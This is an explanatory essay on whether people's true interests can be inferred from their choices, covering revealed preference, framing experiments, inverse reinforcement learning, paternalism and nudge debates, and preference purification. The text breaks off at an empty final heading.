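# Inferring people's true interests from their choices, and the limits of that inference for AI

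## What does it mean to infer someone's interests from their choices?

Inferring interests from choices means working out what a person wants, or what is good for them, by watching what they do. An economist does this when she treats a shopper's purchases as a measure of the shopper's well-being, and the designers of a film-recommendation system do it when they treat a click as a sign of taste. But people often choose things that they or others later describe as bad for them. Anyone who calls such a choice mistaken is appealing to the person's *true interests*, meaning what is in fact good for the person or what they would want if they made no errors. *Paternalism* is acting on that appeal by bypassing or overriding the person's choice for their own good.

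Political philosophers disagree about whether anyone can claim to know another person's true interests. Behavioural economists, who study how real choices depart from the textbook model of rationality, need some account of true interests before they can call a policy an improvement. Computer scientists ran into the same problem when they tried to build machines that learn people's values from their behaviour.

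### Choosing, preferring, preferring on reflection, and benefiting

In 1998, Read and van Leeuwen published a field experiment in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Some chose after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. According to *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), the late-afternoon group was more likely to choose an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, even though the snack would arrive at the same time next week.

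When one of these workers ticks the box for the Mars bar at five o'clock, she makes a choice, which is an action that anyone can observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as her rating one snack above another. Her choice and her preference can differ because her choice also depends on what she believes. If she thinks the apples are always bruised, she may tick the Mars bar even though she prefers a good apple to any chocolate. She can also have preferences that no choice of hers could express, for instance about which prize she wins in a lottery.

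Suppose her doctor has a test result she hasn't seen, and it would put her off sugar. What she would prefer if she knew the result is a third thing, distinct from her present preference. Philosophers speak of "ideally considered" preferences, which Richard Arneson described as those a person would have after thorough deliberation "with full pertinent information, in a calm mood, while thinking clearly". There is no easy way to work these out from a person's actual preferences and circumstances.

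What benefits her may be different again. A person's *welfare* is how well their life goes for them, and competing accounts identify it with good material conditions, the satisfaction of the person's wishes, or a state of mind such as happiness. Only the account based on wishes makes welfare a matter of preference, and even on that account, getting what she wants may not benefit her. The worker might order the apple to set her daughter an example, which would be good for her daughter and perhaps not for her. Because people choose out of concern for others, for justice and for tradition as well as for themselves, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that it does not seem possible to tie preferences closely to both choice and welfare.

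Economists have often measured people's welfare by how far their preferences are satisfied, and inferred those preferences from their choices. Each step is convenient, but together they treat whatever a person chooses as good for that person.

### Revealed preference and the weak axiom

Nineteenth-century economists largely assumed that people seek pleasure and prefer whatever yields more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and argued that social scientists should make do with rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to the mind. A *revealed preference* is a ranking of options that an observer infers from a person's choices among them. In its simplest form, an apple ranks at least as high as an orange if the person ever takes the apple when she could have had the orange. Most economists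 still treat preference as something mental, but they use Samuelson's method to build rankings from data and to test whether a ranking exists.

The test is a consistency condition called the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. If a person chooses *x* from a menu that also contains *y*, she must never choose *y* and reject *x* from a menu that contains both.

Suppose a dinner guest's possible options for dessert are an apple, an orange or nothing. She takes the apple whenever it is offered, and the orange when the only alternative is nothing. None of these choices reverses another, so she satisfies the axiom, and an observer can rank her options as apple, orange, nothing. Now suppose instead that in pairwise choices she takes the apple over the orange, the orange over nothing, and nothing over the apple. She must then break the axiom when she faces all three options, because whichever one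 she picks, she turned it down for one of the other two in a pairwise choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler and more awkward violation of the axiom. Erna, a guest at an acquaintance's house, can have the last apple in the fruit basket or nothing. She is polite, so she takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. Adding the orange reverses her choice between the apple and nothing, which the axiom rules out. Yet Erna has made no mistake. She cares about leaving something for others, and the list of options (apple, orange, nothing) doesn't show this.

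Erna passes if the list treats "the last piece of fruit" and "an apple when there is also an orange" as different options. But an observer who can redescribe options this freely can make anyone pass, because no option ever has to appear on two menus. Someone has to decide which differences between situations give a person good reason to choose differently, and the choices don't determine that.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that someone chooses well. A man who always takes cigarettes over chewing gum, and chewing gum over nothing, satisfies the axiom, but he may still wish he didn't smoke. Consistency guarantees that a ranking fits his choices, but not that he would endorse that ranking or that following it would do him good.

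### The coffee-mug experiment

Erna had a reason for her reversal, but sometimes people's choices shift and it is hard to find any reason. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) randomly divided 77 students at Simon Fraser University into three groups. They gave each "seller" a coffee mug and asked whether the student would sell it at each of a series of prices from $0 to $9.25. At the same prices, they asked each "chooser" whether the student would rather have a mug or the cash, and each "buyer" whether the student would pay that much for a mug. The median valuation was $7.12 among sellers, $3.12 among choosers and $2.87 among buyers. A repeat with 117 students at the University of British Columbia, this time with the price tags left on the mugs, gave medians of $7.00, $3.50 and $2.00.

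The important comparison is between sellers and choosers, because at any given price, a student in either group goes home with either a mug or that sum of money. Only the presentation differs, since the seller thinks of giving up a mug and the chooser thinks of gaining one. A feature like this, which changes what people choose without changing their options, is called a *frame*.

At a price of $5, the typical chooser takes the cash and the typical seller keeps the mug. Indifference cannot explain this, because the same thing happens at $4 and at $6, and someone indifferent between a mug and $4 would prefer $6 to the mug. No student gave both answers, so the experimenters did not show that any individual contradicted herself. But they assigned the groups at random, so the typical seller would probably have named something near $3 had she been a chooser.

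Confusion about the rules is also a poor explanation. In four other experiments, Kahneman and colleagues first had students trade tokens that stood for a fixed sum of money, and the students made 91 per cent of the trades that theory predicts. When they traded mugs, pens and other goods under the same rules, the figure fell to 31 per cent, and it did not rise consistently over repeated rounds of trading. In an experiment without money, Knetsch gave one class mugs and offered to swap them for chocolate bars, gave a second class chocolate bars and offered to swap them for mugs, and let a third class choose between the two. In the first class 89 per cent ended up with a mug, compared with 10 per cent in the second and 56 per cent in the third.

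So the way the choice is framed changes how much people value the mug, and it is hard to see why it should. This inconsistency doesn't show that the sellers' $7.12 is too high or that the choosers' $3.12 is too low, because an observer could remove it by changing either number. If the pang of giving something up is a distortion, the choosers are right. But perhaps people notice what a mug is worth to them only once they hold it, in which case the sellers are right. The results fit both of these readings, and they also fit the view of Kahneman and colleagues that ownership has a real effect on preferences and the gap is often not a mistake.

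Infante and colleagues, who make this point about the mugs, contrast them with household energy. In some markets, rival suppliers sell exactly the same product on different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. We can fairly safely call this a mistake because everyone agrees that paying less for the same thing is better. That standard comes from outside the customers' choices of tariff, which often conflict with it. No similar standard exists for a mug, or for the choice between an apple and a Mars bar.

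### From choices to reward functions

Computer scientists study a version of this problem called *inverse reinforcement learning*. They describe an agent's behaviour as a *policy*, which specifies what it does in every situation. They describe what the agent wants as a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation, higher for better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for a policy that scores well. In inverse reinforcement learning, the aim is to recover the reward function by observing the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

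Inverse reinforcement learning is closely related to Samuelson's work. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses the same procedure as economists, checking whether the data are consistent with someone maximising a utility function and then estimating the set of utility functions that would fit. The machine-learning version usually deals with long sequences of actions, where a step may make sense only because of what it leads to later.

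Ng and Russell's formulation depends heavily on the assumption that behaviour is optimal. If a driver who takes the long way home every evening is driving optimally, he must like something about the long road, perhaps the view. But he may only want to get home quickly and be bad at judging distances. To choose between these explanations, an observer needs an assumption about how the driver turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the rule that turns a reward function into a policy the *planner*, whether or not that rule is rational. The planner includes the driver's biases, forgetfulness and short-sightedness, while the reward function describes what he wants. Behavioural economists draw a similar distinction when they try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on without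 error. In both cases, the observer sees only behaviour, which results from both the person's preferences and how the person acts on them.

Most methods still assume that people's planning is roughly optimal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumption fits poorly when someone is still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who samples several genres before settling on thrillers. The paper instead makes a weaker assumption, that the viewer's average loss from poor picks shrinks towards zero over time. Under this assumption, an observer who always copies the viewer's latest pick does almost exactly as well as the viewer, but no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much the viewer values everything else.

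### Why not simply imitate?

For some purposes, a machine can copy a person's latest choice without inferring a reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that when the aim is only to reproduce what a person does, it doesn't matter much whether the inferred preferences are the person's real ones. It matters a great deal when the aim is to find out what the person wants.

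Armstrong and Mindermann write that copying a person's policy is not enough when the machine has to outperform people, work in surroundings where nobody has shown it what to do, or be open to human interpretation. A perfect copy of the driver would also take the long way home. To improve on him, a machine needs a standard for what counts as better, and his policy does not contain one. The short road is better if he wants to get home fast and worse if he wants the view. The editor who introduced Paul Christiano's essay on inferring human goals concluded that getting better-than-human performance out of inferred preferences requires understanding how humans are biased, and that this seems very hard even with unlimited data.

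But imitators can do better than this argument suggests. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model only to predict the moves in records of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in those records. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how this can happen, using simulated experts who wrote sentences about an invented world. When each of 100 experts had only a fifth of the facts right, a model trained on all their sentences still answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. The experts made independent errors, so their wrong answers were scattered while their correct ones agreed. By always giving its most probable answer, the model in effect chose the experts' most common answer, which was usually correct.

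A vote removes only errors that people do not share, and Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often hold the same misconceptions. They found that a model can still beat its sources if people write mostly about what they know. Neither remedy helps with the mugs. Sellers as a group lean towards a high price and choosers towards a low one, so a machine that imitated sellers would settle near $7, and one that imitated choosers near $3. It is also unclear how anyone could tell that a machine had done better than its sources at judging what a mug is worth to a student, or what a life should contain. Chess has rules that determine who won, and the researchers who invented the world of facts had the correct answers, but nobody has an answer key for these questions.

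That leaves the questions of whether we can test claims about a person's "true interests", so that they could turn out to be wrong, and whether we could do so using only the person's choices. Answering one question would not automatically answer the other, since there might be a good test that uses other evidence.

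## Can a claim about someone's true interests be tested?

To test a claim about someone's true interests, we need to know what we would see if the claim were false. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that he doesn't really want to smoke. If he keeps smoking, she blames addiction, and if he says he enjoys it, she says he is fooling himself. She may be right, but unless she can name something he might do or say that would prove her wrong, his behaviour doesn't support her claim.

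### False needs, real interests and sour grapes

In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), the philosopher Herbert Marcuse divided people's needs into true ones and false ones, which "particular social interests" impose on people in order to repress them. He thought most of the prevailing needs to relax, have fun and buy what the advertisements show were false. Satisfying such a need may make someone happy, but Marcuse called the result "euphoria in unhappiness" because it can stop people from noticing what is wrong with their society. So neither a person's pleasure nor her sincere protest counts as evidence against his claim that her need is false. He accepted that individuals must ultimately decide for themselves which of their needs are true, but only when they are free to give their own answer. Since he thought they weren't yet free, the only evidence he would accept couldn't yet be collected.

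Steven Lukes, a political theorist, made a similar idea easier to test in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Powerful people can force others to comply or keep others' complaints off the political agenda. Lukes argued that they can also shape what others want, so that no complaint arises. To show that this has happened, a researcher has to say what people would otherwise have wanted. Lukes defined people's real interests as what they would choose with relative autonomy, independently of the power in question.

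Lukes took an example from Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, while Gary, where US Steel dominated the economy, didn't pass one until 1962. The people of Gary had the same reasons to want clean air, and Lukes thought it safe to assume they would rather not be poisoned, so long as clean air didn't mean losing their jobs.

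In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster examined how people come to want only what they can get. The title refers to the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive. They adjust to a narrow set of options through a process the person doesn't notice, unlike a deliberate decision to be content with what one has. If a woman whose family would never let her work says that she has no wish to, her contentment may be adaptive or it may be genuine, and we can't tell which from her words alone.

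In *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that people sometimes choose badly because they lack information, can't think everything through or give in to temptation, and that they would choose differently without these limits. They conclude that planners should steer people towards better options while leaving them free to pick others. They later called such steering a nudge, and wrote in *Nudge* (2008) that it should make choosers better off, "as judged by themselves".

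### Berlin's warning

Isaiah Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, explained how talk of a true self can become an excuse for coercion. He distinguished negative freedom, which depends on how many options are open to a person, from positive freedom, which consists in being one's own master. Self-mastery requires one part of a person, such as his reason, to rule and another part to obey. A ruler can then claim to know what the person's reason wants, force him to do it, and deny having used force on the ground that his true self wanted it all along.

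Berlin accepted that we may sometimes coerce people for their own good when they can't see it. But he attacked the further step of telling them they had chosen it. He thought this step had often let rulers repress people in the name of liberty.

Lukes answered that the people concerned must identify their own real interests by choosing under conditions of relative autonomy, and that the powerful have no say in it. Charles Taylor, replying to Berlin in 1979, argued that someone can be wrong about what matters to her, as when spite or an irrational fear makes her wreck something she values. It doesn't follow that any official knows better. Thaler and Sunstein's answer is to let anyone who disagrees with the planner ignore him.

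These answers limit what anyone may do with a claim about true interests, but they don't help us find out whether the claim is correct. Berlin's warning applies most strongly when the person making the claim treats every objection as a sign that the objector doesn't know their own true interests. A test would protect people from this by giving them a way to prove the claim wrong.

The table lists the main candidates, for a claim that some option is bad for a person who keeps choosing it.

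| Test | What would count against the claim | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | She learns the relevant facts and still chooses the option | An adviser or researcher, for a few facts at a time |
| Freedom from domination | Nobody has power over her in the matter any longer, and she still chooses it | Historians and social scientists, usually after events they didn't control |
| Hindsight | She looks back on the choice and is glad of it | The person herself, or anyone who asks her later |
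| Advance consent | She turns down an easy offer to restrict her own access to the option | Employers, firms and governments |
| Changed circumstances | Her alternatives improve and she goes on choosing it | Anyone who can observe her before and after |

### What would she choose if she knew everything?

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt described a procedure called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and at the right moments. Brandt counted a desire as irrational if it would fade under this treatment and rational if it would survive. A doctor who claims that smoking is against a patient's true interests could at least begin this test. Each time he reached for a cigarette, she could show him what smoking does to the lungs. If he still wanted to smoke at the end, she would have to withdraw her claim.

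Peter Railton (1986) asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual, uninformed person to want. This differs from asking what the informed version would want for itself, since someone who knew everything would have no use for a dictionary, while the actual person might. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, will make him feel worse. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. We can test this by giving Lonnie some water and seeing whether he feels better. The test works because we already know that he wants to stop feeling ill.

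Researchers can also run small versions of the test on real decisions. Thaler and Sunstein describe one in which Shlomo Benartzi and Thaler asked employees to bring in their retirement investment statements. They then showed each employee the range of retirement incomes to expect from three unlabelled portfolios. One was the employee's own, and the other two matched the average and median choices of their colleagues. Only 20 per cent preferred their own portfolio to the median one. This is good evidence that many of them would have chosen differently if they had seen the likely results, although displaying the results differently might have changed their ratings.

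The way information is presented can greatly affect what people choose. Sunstein and Thaler (2003) report in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* that people are far more likely to agree to a risky operation when they hear that 90 per cent of patients are alive after five years than when they hear that 10 per cent are dead. The two statements carry the same information, yet the wording affects even doctors. A fully informed patient would know both figures, but someone still has to decide which she hears first and which she dwells on.

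David Sobel argued in 1994 that the problem is worse when we compare whole lives. To know what a life is like, a person may have to live it, and some lives depend on ignorance of the alternatives. Someone who has spent years in a modern city can't find out what it is like to be Amish and have known nothing else. If she lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones. Even if we could wipe her memory after each life and restore all the memories at the end, we would have no reason to expect her to reach a single verdict.

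Connie Rosati, writing a year later, doubted that the verdict would have any authority. People of different characters respond differently to the same facts, and a being able to take in all the facts would need a character very unlike the person's own, so it is unclear why she should care what it wants. In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo raises a similar objection about perfectly rational selves, since satisfying their wishes might leave the actual person indifferent or even deeply upset. He adds that even a perfectly rational person may prefer to suffer a harm in someone else's place, so what she wants can still differ from what is good for her.

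Railton's version partly answers this. A fully informed adviser would know that the actual person was going to be upset, and could allow for it. But Sobel suspected that such an adviser might see an ordinary, ignorant life much as we see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that it wasn't worth living. The adviser therefore needs the facts and also the right attitude toward the person, which information doesn't supply.

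Another reply is that these difficulties only show how hard it is to discover what an informed person would want. That answers the complaint that nobody could absorb so many facts, but it fails if the same person would end up with different wishes depending on the order in which they learned them, because then there is nothing definite to discover. A more modest approach is to test claims about particular facts rather than total information. If the patient gives up sugar when the doctor shows him a test result, no matter how she words it, she has good reason to say that his earlier choice depended on his not knowing the result.

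### What would people choose if nobody dominated them?

Lukes looked for moments when power had weakened or people had a chance to escape it, because nobody can remove domination from a society as an experiment. One of his examples was the Indian caste system. Many people at the bottom took opportunities to leave it by converting to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism. Few should have done so if they had truly accepted their rank, which suggests that they hadn't agreed with it even when they were quiet.

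This sort of evidence can also count against Lukes. If the people of Gary had kept voting against clean-air laws after US Steel lost its power over the town, he would have had to reconsider his claim. Comparisons between towns are weaker evidence, because Gary and East Chicago differed in other ways, and some residents may have thought steady wages were worth the dirty air.

The harder problem is to say when people count as free. Someone who leaves her caste for a new religion now has religious teachers, who also influence what she wants. If a critic can always reply that people aren't free *yet*, no result can refute him, which is also the problem with Marcuse's position. The critic can avoid this by naming the power he has in mind and the change that would remove it. For example, a secret ballot would test the claim that tenants vote for the landlord's candidate only because he can see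 their ballots, but it wouldn't test the claim that they don't know their true interests.

### Hindsight and advance consent

A much easier test is to ask people afterwards whether they are glad. But the choice, or the policy that steered it, may have changed the person who judges it. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother. He also imagines a man called Jonathan, who likes talking on his phone as he drives. Vivid warnings make him stop, and afterwards he can't imagine why anyone would do it. His approval seems to justify the warnings. In another of Sunstein's examples, an employer automatically enrols a woman called Mary in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it. In a parallel world she starts out in an expensive plan with fuller cover, and she likes that one too. Her approval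 can't show which plan is better for her, because she would have approved of either.

In hindsight, people also tend to judge a choice by its outcome. A woman who turned down travel insurance and then broke her leg will wish she had bought it, but she may have been right not to.

We can guard against the first of these problems by asking people to agree beforehand. Thaler and Sunstein describe a savings scheme called Save More Tomorrow, in which employees sign up to put more into their pension every time they get a raise. They can leave whenever they like. In the first company to use the scheme, those who joined went from saving 3.5 per cent of their pay to 11.6 per cent in a little over two years, and very few dropped out. These employees agreed in advance and went on agreeing, which is much stronger evidence than approval at either time alone. It isn't evidence about the colleagues who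 never joined. The wording of the offer may also have mattered, since employees were asked to give up part of a future raise and none of their present pay.

To gauge how many people want this sort of help, Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70 per cent said that they did. The economist Robert Sugden replied that admitting to *any* issue, large or small, is weak evidence of wanting help. He also noted that the question began by telling respondents that many people believe they have such an issue, which nudges them to say yes. He would rather count how many people use devices that restrain them, such as the "panic button" that locks online gamblers out of their accounts for a fixed period. According to a news report on a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, the button was used on about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one user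 in 900.

That is a better test than the survey, because a gambler who presses the button gives something up. Still, the weekly figure would add up over a year if different people pressed it each week, and those with the worst problem may be the least likely to press it. A gambler may also lock his account on Monday morning and regret it on Saturday night. To call the Monday decision his true wish, we have to assume that he judges better when he is calm. Most of us would accept that assumption, but we can't confirm it from his two conflicting reactions.

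### What does she do when circumstances really change?

A good claim about what someone wants should predict what she will do in situations quite unlike her present one, where she has different information and expects other people to behave differently. Suppose a man always stays late at the office. He says he loves the work, and his sister says he is afraid of being the first to leave. Both explanations fit his present behaviour equally well, but they predict different behaviour if his colleagues all start going home at five. If he leaves with them, his sister was probably right. This test doesn't require anyone to imagine an ideal version of him, and it could show either explanation to be wrong.

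Elster separated adaptation from learning by whether a change in preference reverses when the person's circumstances do. Suppose someone who has always lived in a village and prefers it moves to the city, and after a year prefers the city. She may come to like wherever she lives, or she may have learned what cities are like. If she moves back and soon prefers the village again, adaptation seems the better explanation. If she keeps missing the city, having now tried both, learning seems more likely.

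But a change of circumstances can alter what a person wants even when she is not adapting to necessity and has learned nothing. The LessWrong post *preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* gives the example of someone who prefers oranges only because she has been eating apples all week. She may want apples today and wrongly believe she will still want them tomorrow, when she will want oranges. The post uses this to argue for assessing her preferences over a period of time instead of asking once. The villager who goes back may also be tired of the city, and need another year before she knows which she prefers.

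This test depends less than any other candidate on a condition that nobody can produce, but its results are the most limited. They show what a person wants in each set of circumstances. If she wants different things in different circumstances, they don't show which circumstances should count.

### The cafeteria

Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example is a case of this sort. The director of a company cafeteria notices that people take more of whatever comes early in the line. She has to put the food in some order, and she could choose the one she thinks will leave customers best off, choose at random, or try to make customers as fat as possible. Thaler and Sunstein doubt that anyone would recommend the last two. In the longer of their 2003 papers, they add the option of giving customers what they would choose on their own. But they argue that if the order significantly affects what people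 pick, customers have no true preferences in any formal sense for her to follow.

The standard "as judged by themselves" can give conflicting answers when a person's judgement changes with the options on display. Sunstein describes Gretchen, who knowingly ate high-calorie meals and liked them a lot. After her employer moved the salads and fruit to the most visible place, she chose those instead and liked them a lot too. The old display was better by her earlier judgement, but the new one is better by her later judgement, which might change again if the employer moved everything back. Asking what she would choose if she made no mistakes doesn't resolve the conflict, because Sunstein stipulates that she has no behavioural bias to correct.

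The director could also ask Gretchen which *display* she would like. If she has a firm view, perhaps because she wants to lose weight, her own judgement would settle the matter. If she has no view, or if her view depends on how the director puts the question, the director has the same problem with her choice of display as with her choice of food.

Sugden's general point is that we can't use a judgement that depends on its context to decide which context to judge from. The judgement may also change again after the nudge has worked. Another of Sunstein's characters, Thomas, agrees to an operation after his doctor emphasises what he could lose without it. Sugden points out that if Thomas then looks at a website that emphasises the operation's risks, he may wish he had refused.

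Sugden's larger charge is that *Nudge* uses the clause in two senses. Sometimes it refers to judgements that people actually hold, as with a student who wishes she drank less and is grateful for help. It makes sense to say that she wants the nudge, but Sugden doubts that such cases are common. People ignore expert advice for many other reasons, and someone who thinks cake won't harm her because her family is long-lived doesn't feel that she is acting against her own judgement when she eats it. At other times the clause refers to what people would choose if they made no errors. This sense covers far more cases, but the judgement then belongs to a hypothetical inner rational agent, and Sugden sees no psychological reason to believe that such an agent exists. He thinks the book would have been less persuasive if it had used only one sense throughout.

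Sunstein replies that he and Thaler meant the clause to restrain paternalists, not to clear themselves of paternalism, which they openly embrace. He also points to many cases where people have clear goals and need help reaching them, such as a heart patient who forgets his pills and is glad of a text message. Sugden agrees that the clause causes no trouble in those cases. For cases like Gretchen's, Sunstein says the clause still rules out some displays, since a salad she disliked would fail it. If the choice is between two displays that would both please her, he accepts that "there is no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis", meaning a direct inquiry into what makes her life go better. That seems right, but it concedes Sugden's point about the cafeteria, since Gretchen's own judgement can rule out a display there but can't determine which one to use.

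In 2003, Thaler and Sunstein suggested that a planner who can't measure welfare directly might pick whatever the majority would choose if asked, make everyone choose explicitly, or pick the arrangement that the fewest people opt out of. They admitted that the majority's choice may itself depend on the starting point, which would make the first method circular. To show how much the starting point can matter, they cite a pension study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, in which initial enrolment was 49 per cent when employees had to sign up and 86 per cent when the employer enrolled them automatically. Other research found that forcing employees to choose gave a result in between.

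The pension case is nevertheless stronger than the cafeteria case. Most employees who start outside the plan eventually join it, at least where the employer adds to their contributions, and very few who start inside it leave. Inertia would keep both groups where they started, so it can't explain why people mostly move into the plan. If automatically enrolled employees had left as readily as the others joined, that would have counted against the claim that they wanted a pension. Gretchen's choices show no such drift, since they change with the display.

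### Paying more for the same electricity

Compare her with one of the energy customers who miss the cheapest tariff, paying £900 a year when another supplier would charge £800 for the same electricity. By all the tests, the customer is making a mistake. Once she knows the prices, she wants the cheaper tariff. She would have said the same in advance, she is glad afterwards, and she doesn't go back to the more expensive supplier if someone rearranges the price list.

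In a slightly different and harder case, Sunstein's George gets cheap electricity from coal. He cares about both the environment and money, and he is content with this. The government then switches everyone to slightly more expensive wind power unless they object. George doesn't object, and says he likes the change. The electricity itself is the same, but he cares where it comes from, and this conflicts with his wish to save money. Telling him the price and the emissions won't settle how much cleaner air is worth to him, and he seems to be content with whichever option is the default.

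The first case is easy because the customer's options differ in only one respect that she cares about, price, and she always wants to pay less, not because somebody has found a bias in her reasoning. Berlin observed that when people agree about ends, the only questions left are technical ones about means. Even here, we make an assumption about what she cares about when we use the word "identical". She may stay with the more expensive supplier because it answers the phone, or because she doesn't trust the other one to send correct bills. We can check this by showing her both prices and offering to do the paperwork. If she says no and gives a reason like that, we should stop calling her choice a mistake. If we made George the same offer, he might well accept whichever tariff we had already put him on.

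## Is there a consistent set of preferences beneath people's mistakes?

The customer who overpays for electricity wants to pay less, but her choice of tariff doesn't reflect this. Many behavioural economists think inconsistent choices usually work the same way. If a man's lunch depends on how the cafeteria lays out its counter, they assume that he has a settled preference between the dishes and that something in his psychology interferes with it. An economist who understood the interference could then infer the preference. The philosopher Daniel Hausman called this procedure *preference purification*.

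### From an inconsistency to a true preference

Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment is a good test case. Workers chose less healthy snacks for the following week if they ordered in the late afternoon. Suppose one of them would order an apple after lunch and a Mars bar at five o'clock.

An economist who wants to purify her preferences starts from that inconsistency. He calls it a mistake because the time at which she orders gives her no good reason to change her mind. She knows what both snacks taste like and that she gets hungry every afternoon. He then looks for the psychological cause and removes its effect. Hunger draws her attention to filling food and makes it easy to imagine being hungry next week, so he disregards what she orders when hungry and takes the apple to be her true preference.

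Removing her hunger may not correct the error. Hunger may make her overestimate next week's appetite, but a full stomach may make her underestimate it. If the snack is due late in the afternoon, her five o'clock order might be the better forecast. As with the coffee mugs, we can't tell from the inconsistency which choice is the mistake.

Economists often use a mathematical model to remove the effect of mistakes from people's choices. In a model by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), a rational consumer gives each attribute of a product a fixed weight, while a real consumer gives extra weight to whatever stands out. With enough data on her choices, an economist can estimate the extra weight and remove it.

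Suppose an apple scores 3 for taste and 6 for health, and a Mars bar scores 6 and 2. After lunch the worker weights taste and health equally, so she orders the apple, which scores 9 to the Mars bar's 8. At five o'clock she counts taste double, so she orders the Mars bar, which now scores 14 to the apple's 12. If the extra weight on taste is a distortion, removing it gives the apple. But she would place the same orders if she really did care twice as much about taste and lost sight of this after a good lunch. Removing that distortion would give the Mars bar. The economist can recover her true weights only if he has already decided what an undistorted choice looks like.

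Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001) correct inconsistent choices using expected utility theory, which ranks risky options by the average value of their outcomes, weighted by probability. They imagine a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. The doctor fits a model in which people weight probabilities unevenly and feel losses more keenly than gains. She then removes both tendencies from the model, as expected utility theory requires, and chooses the treatment using the preferences that remain. Infante and colleagues object that people who answer such questions don't have false beliefs about the probabilities, because the questions state them. If the patient chose as if he believed different probabilities, that shows only that his answers depart from the theory.

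### The inner rational agent

According to Infante and colleagues, all these methods treat a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The agent knows what it wants, but the shell gives it poor information, makes mistakes in calculation and fails to carry out its decisions. Purification tries to work out what the agent wants despite these faults. *‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), a reply to Hausman, clarifies that the inner agent stands for the assumption that everyone has a capacity to reason, without error, to judgements about their own good that stay the same in every context. The paper doesn't accuse anyone of literally believing that such an agent exists.

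They argue that psychology does not support this assumption. To explain why people buy whatever is at the front of the counter, we only need to know how the display affects their attention and how attention affects the weight they give to taste or health. Labelling one pattern of attention "correct" adds nothing to the explanation. It also doesn't help to identify the inner agent with the slow, deliberate thinking that Daniel Kahneman calls System 2. That kind of thinking evolved later than fast, automatic thinking and seems mostly to help when fast thinking runs into difficulty, so we have no reason to expect it to produce a full set of preferences on its own.

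This complaint doesn't show much by itself. A psychologist can explain how a child adds a column of figures without mentioning the correct total, and the child can still get it wrong. But arithmetic gives the correct total, whatever goes on in the child's head. Economists who purify preferences have no equivalent standard. They list things that interfere with good reasoning, such as inattention and weak will, but they don't say what good reasoning about a snack consists of, or why it should always end in a ranking.

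### A perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

Infante and colleagues use a thought experiment to ask whether correcting people's mistakes would reveal consistent preferences. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and knows every published fact. Otherwise he is like Joe, an ordinary man who chooses cream cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. If Joe's choices depend on the display only because he reasons badly, SuperReasoner should choose the same food however the counter is arranged.

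SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts may not settle which is worth more to him, since nobody has shown that there is a formula for converting health into enjoyment. Even if an item's place on the counter is no reason to value it more, he has Joe's feelings, so he is drawn to whatever is in front. Infante and colleagues think he would break no principle of sound reasoning by acting on that inclination. If they are right, someone who reasons without error could, like Joe, choose differently when the display changes.

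One response is that a truly rational person must have a ranking of all his options. In that case SuperReasoner would have to make up the missing part, perhaps by resolving always to take the fruit. But the cafeteria director could not work out from anything about Joe which choice SuperReasoner had made, and it would be odd to say that Joe had this invented preference all along.

It is also unclear why rationality should require a complete ranking. Philosophers and economists often argue that people with inconsistent preferences can lose money for nothing. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may pay a little for each swap and end up with what she had at the start. Infante and colleagues reply that a person who refuses every swap, whatever she owns, can't lose money this way, even though no ranking of the goods would explain her behaviour.

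The thought experiment shows that a perfect reasoner could still choose based on how the options are displayed, but it assumes that SuperReasoner's reasons don't settle the choice. It doesn't show how often this is true of ordinary people.

### Joe in front of the mirror

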